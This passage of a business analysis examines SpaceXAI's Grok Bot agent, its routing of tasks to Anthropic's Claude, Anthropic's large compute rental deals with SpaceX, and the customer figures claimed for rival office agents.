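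A company can therefore win customers with a better product even if a rival has the better model. Grok Bot beat Cowork in RuntimeWire's small September test, which is consistent with this. When both products use Opus 5.5, a customer must choose between them on other grounds, such as price or whether the agent can use a supplier's website with the laptop closed. Cowork still could not do that in late November.

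Relying on Anthropic has disadvantages for SpaceXAI. Anthropic sets the price of its models, can release a new one in Cowork first, and still earns money from the work Claude does when a customer picks Grok Bot. Anthropic had accepted a similar arrangement with Microsoft, whose Copilot Cowork it helped build.

OpenAI has less to gain, because access to Claude makes Grok Bot a stronger competitor to ChatGPT Work, and OpenAI earns nothing from Grok Bot unless the router also sends jobs to OpenAI's models. SpaceXAI has not ruled that out, since Musk's post also mentioned "other leading APIs".

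### Did Musk concede that Grok was not good enough?

The Spanish headline *Elon Musk dobla las manos* (Miranda, 2026) presents the announcement as Musk giving in. That reading has some merit. Musk promised customers whatever was "most likely to give you the best outcome", so naming Opus 5.5 implied that it beat Grok at some tasks. SpaceXAI had released Grok 4.7 only 16 days earlier, so he wasn't comparing Opus 5.5 with an old model. Midjourney and Suno are weaker evidence that he gave in, since they make images and music.

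The August test results also support this reading. Grok 4.6 scored close to Opus 5 on Artificial Analysis' general index but well below it on the hardest version of Terminal-Bench.

Claude had impressed Cursor's staff before October. Anthropic's *Working at the frontier* describes how they tested Claude Fable 5 on vague programming requests, where the model had to work out what the user's problem was. It scored so well that they suspected cheating, but when they read its reasoning they saw it "dig out wins that no other model was doing previously". Anthropic published this to promote Fable, so praise is to be expected, but it came from staff at the company that runs Grok Bot's computers.

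But SpaceXAI is still making models. It advertised Grok 4.7 as twice as fast as comparable models at half the price, and released a new voice model a week after Musk's post. The admission was also not entirely new, since SpaceXAI had claimed in July that Grok 4.5 beat some of its rivals' models, but not their largest and latest.

Musk may instead have been describing an ordinary way to sell an agent. Cursor's *available models* lists Claude, GPT and Gemini models alongside Grok, and Cursor's router for its code editor lets users favour cost, intelligence or a balance of the two. Using several models makes commercial sense because a fast, cheap model can sort an inbox while a more expensive one works out why two sets of accounts don't match. Musk's distinction between simple and complex questions fits this approach.

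Unlike Cursor's code editor, Grok Bot doesn't let customers choose an outside model and pay its list price. Cursor recommends Grok 4.7 for "the hardest, longest-running tasks". If Grok were the best choice for all of those tasks, a router designed to get the best outcome would rarely need to send any of them to Opus.

SpaceXAI's use of several models looks more like ordinary business than a concession, since Cursor had built its business on offering several before SpaceX bought it. Including Claude among them looks more like a concession. OpenAI and Anthropic built their office agents around their own models, and SpaceXAI would have had less reason to buy from Anthropic if Grok had been clearly ahead.

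### What Anthropic buys from SpaceX

When Grok Bot launched, Anthropic was already renting capacity at two SpaceX data centres, Colossus and Colossus II, under agreements described in the stock-market filing that Willison quoted in May. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) shows that the companies have since made the deal much larger, by comparing SpaceX's June prospectus with Anthropic's filing of 26 October.

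| Term | SpaceX, June | Anthropic, October |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly payment at the full rate | $1.25 billion | About $3.1 billion, expected from December |
| Total | About $44 billion to $46 billion, by Cape Fear Advisors' calculation | Up to $120.5 billion |
| Earliest notice to cancel | About August 2026 | January 2027 for one agreement, March 2027 for another |
| Notice period | 90 days, for either side | 90 days, for either side |

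IT之家's *Anthropic与SpaceX签署最高845亿美元算力协议，可提前90天发通知解除* (2026), citing Reuters, put the compute agreement's maximum value at $84.5 billion on 30 September, but the October filing replaced that figure less than four weeks later. Neither side can give the required 90 days' notice before January, so the agreement will last until at least the spring of 2027 unless they agree to end it sooner.

At the full rate, Anthropic will pay SpaceX almost as much each month as SpaceXAI took in during all of 2025. SpaceXAI probably pays far less for Claude in Grok Bot. The terms Cape Fear Advisors describes do not link the two deals, although the first may have made the second easier to agree on.

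SpaceX reported that one unnamed customer provided 34.5% of its third-quarter revenue, or about $5 billion. Bloomberg reported on 29 October that the customer was Anthropic. Cape Fear Advisors considers this very likely because the amount fits payments rising from the June rate to the October rate.

The rental deal had prompted its own debate in May about whether Musk was abandoning the race to build the best models. Krietzberg raised the question in *Hey Grok, Is Elon Giving Up on A.I.?*, noting that Musk had called Anthropic "evil" less than three months earlier. Tejas Dessai, research director at the investment firm Global X, thought the race "might already be over" and that renting out computers was the better business. David Bader, a computing professor at the New Jersey Institute of Technology, expected such partnerships to become normal because AI companies needed to share the cost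 of data centres.

SpaceX may also have rented out capacity it could not use well. Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*, reported Bloomberg's finding that connection delays and mismatched chips had made it hard to link the site to SpaceX's other data centres for Grok. But in a letter to the US securities regulator on 1 June, SpaceX said it could use the capacity for its own models if Anthropic left. Both accounts may be right, since the agreements also covered Colossus II, but the letter makes reusing the capacity sound easier than Bloomberg's report does.

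Google, another competitor, also rents computing power from SpaceX. It agreed to pay $920 million a month until mid-2029, according to The Straits Times' *SpaceX inks $38.7 billion computing power deal with Google* (2026), whose headline figure is in Singapore dollars.

These deals give SpaceX mixed interests. If Grok Bot took many customers from Cowork, SpaceXAI would earn more from subscriptions, but Anthropic might need less of SpaceX's computing capacity. For now, Anthropic's payments help fund a competitor.

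### How many customers did each product have?

SpaceXAI claimed on 3 September that "thousands of organizations" had adopted Grok Bot in the three weeks since its launch. It named the legal AI company Legora, the server maker Supermicro, and ServiceTitan, which makes software for tradespeople. It said these customers used Grok Bot every day, most heavily outside engineering.

SpaceXAI did not define "adopted". An organisation might count if one employee had tried Grok Bot on its existing paid Cursor plan. Cursor had many business customers before the launch, so reaching thousands of organisations quickly would not have required thousands of new sales. SpaceXAI also mentioned millions of Bots, but one person can create dozens of them.

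The available figures for its rivals count different things:

| Product | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Grok Bot, September | Thousands | Organisations that had "adopted" it since launch |
| OpenAI's Codex, July | More than 5 million, including over 1 million who also used it for other work | People using it each week, mainly for programming |
| Claude Cowork, July | More than 90% | Share of use unrelated to software development, not a number of customers |

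The Codex figure shows how many people were already using an OpenAI agent when Grok Bot arrived, though it is not a count of ChatGPT Work's users. None of the three figures measures how many customers paid for an office agent, so they cannot be used to rank the products.

Krietzberg's article gives a rough idea of how far behind SpaceXAI started. In a survey of 260,000 Americans, 0.174% paid for Grok and 6% paid for ChatGPT. The survey predates Grok Bot and covers chatbot subscriptions, so it leaves out the business customers that came with Cursor.

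By October, Grok Bot also faced competition from Instinct and from Meta's agent Muse, which reportedly had more than 3 million weekly users.
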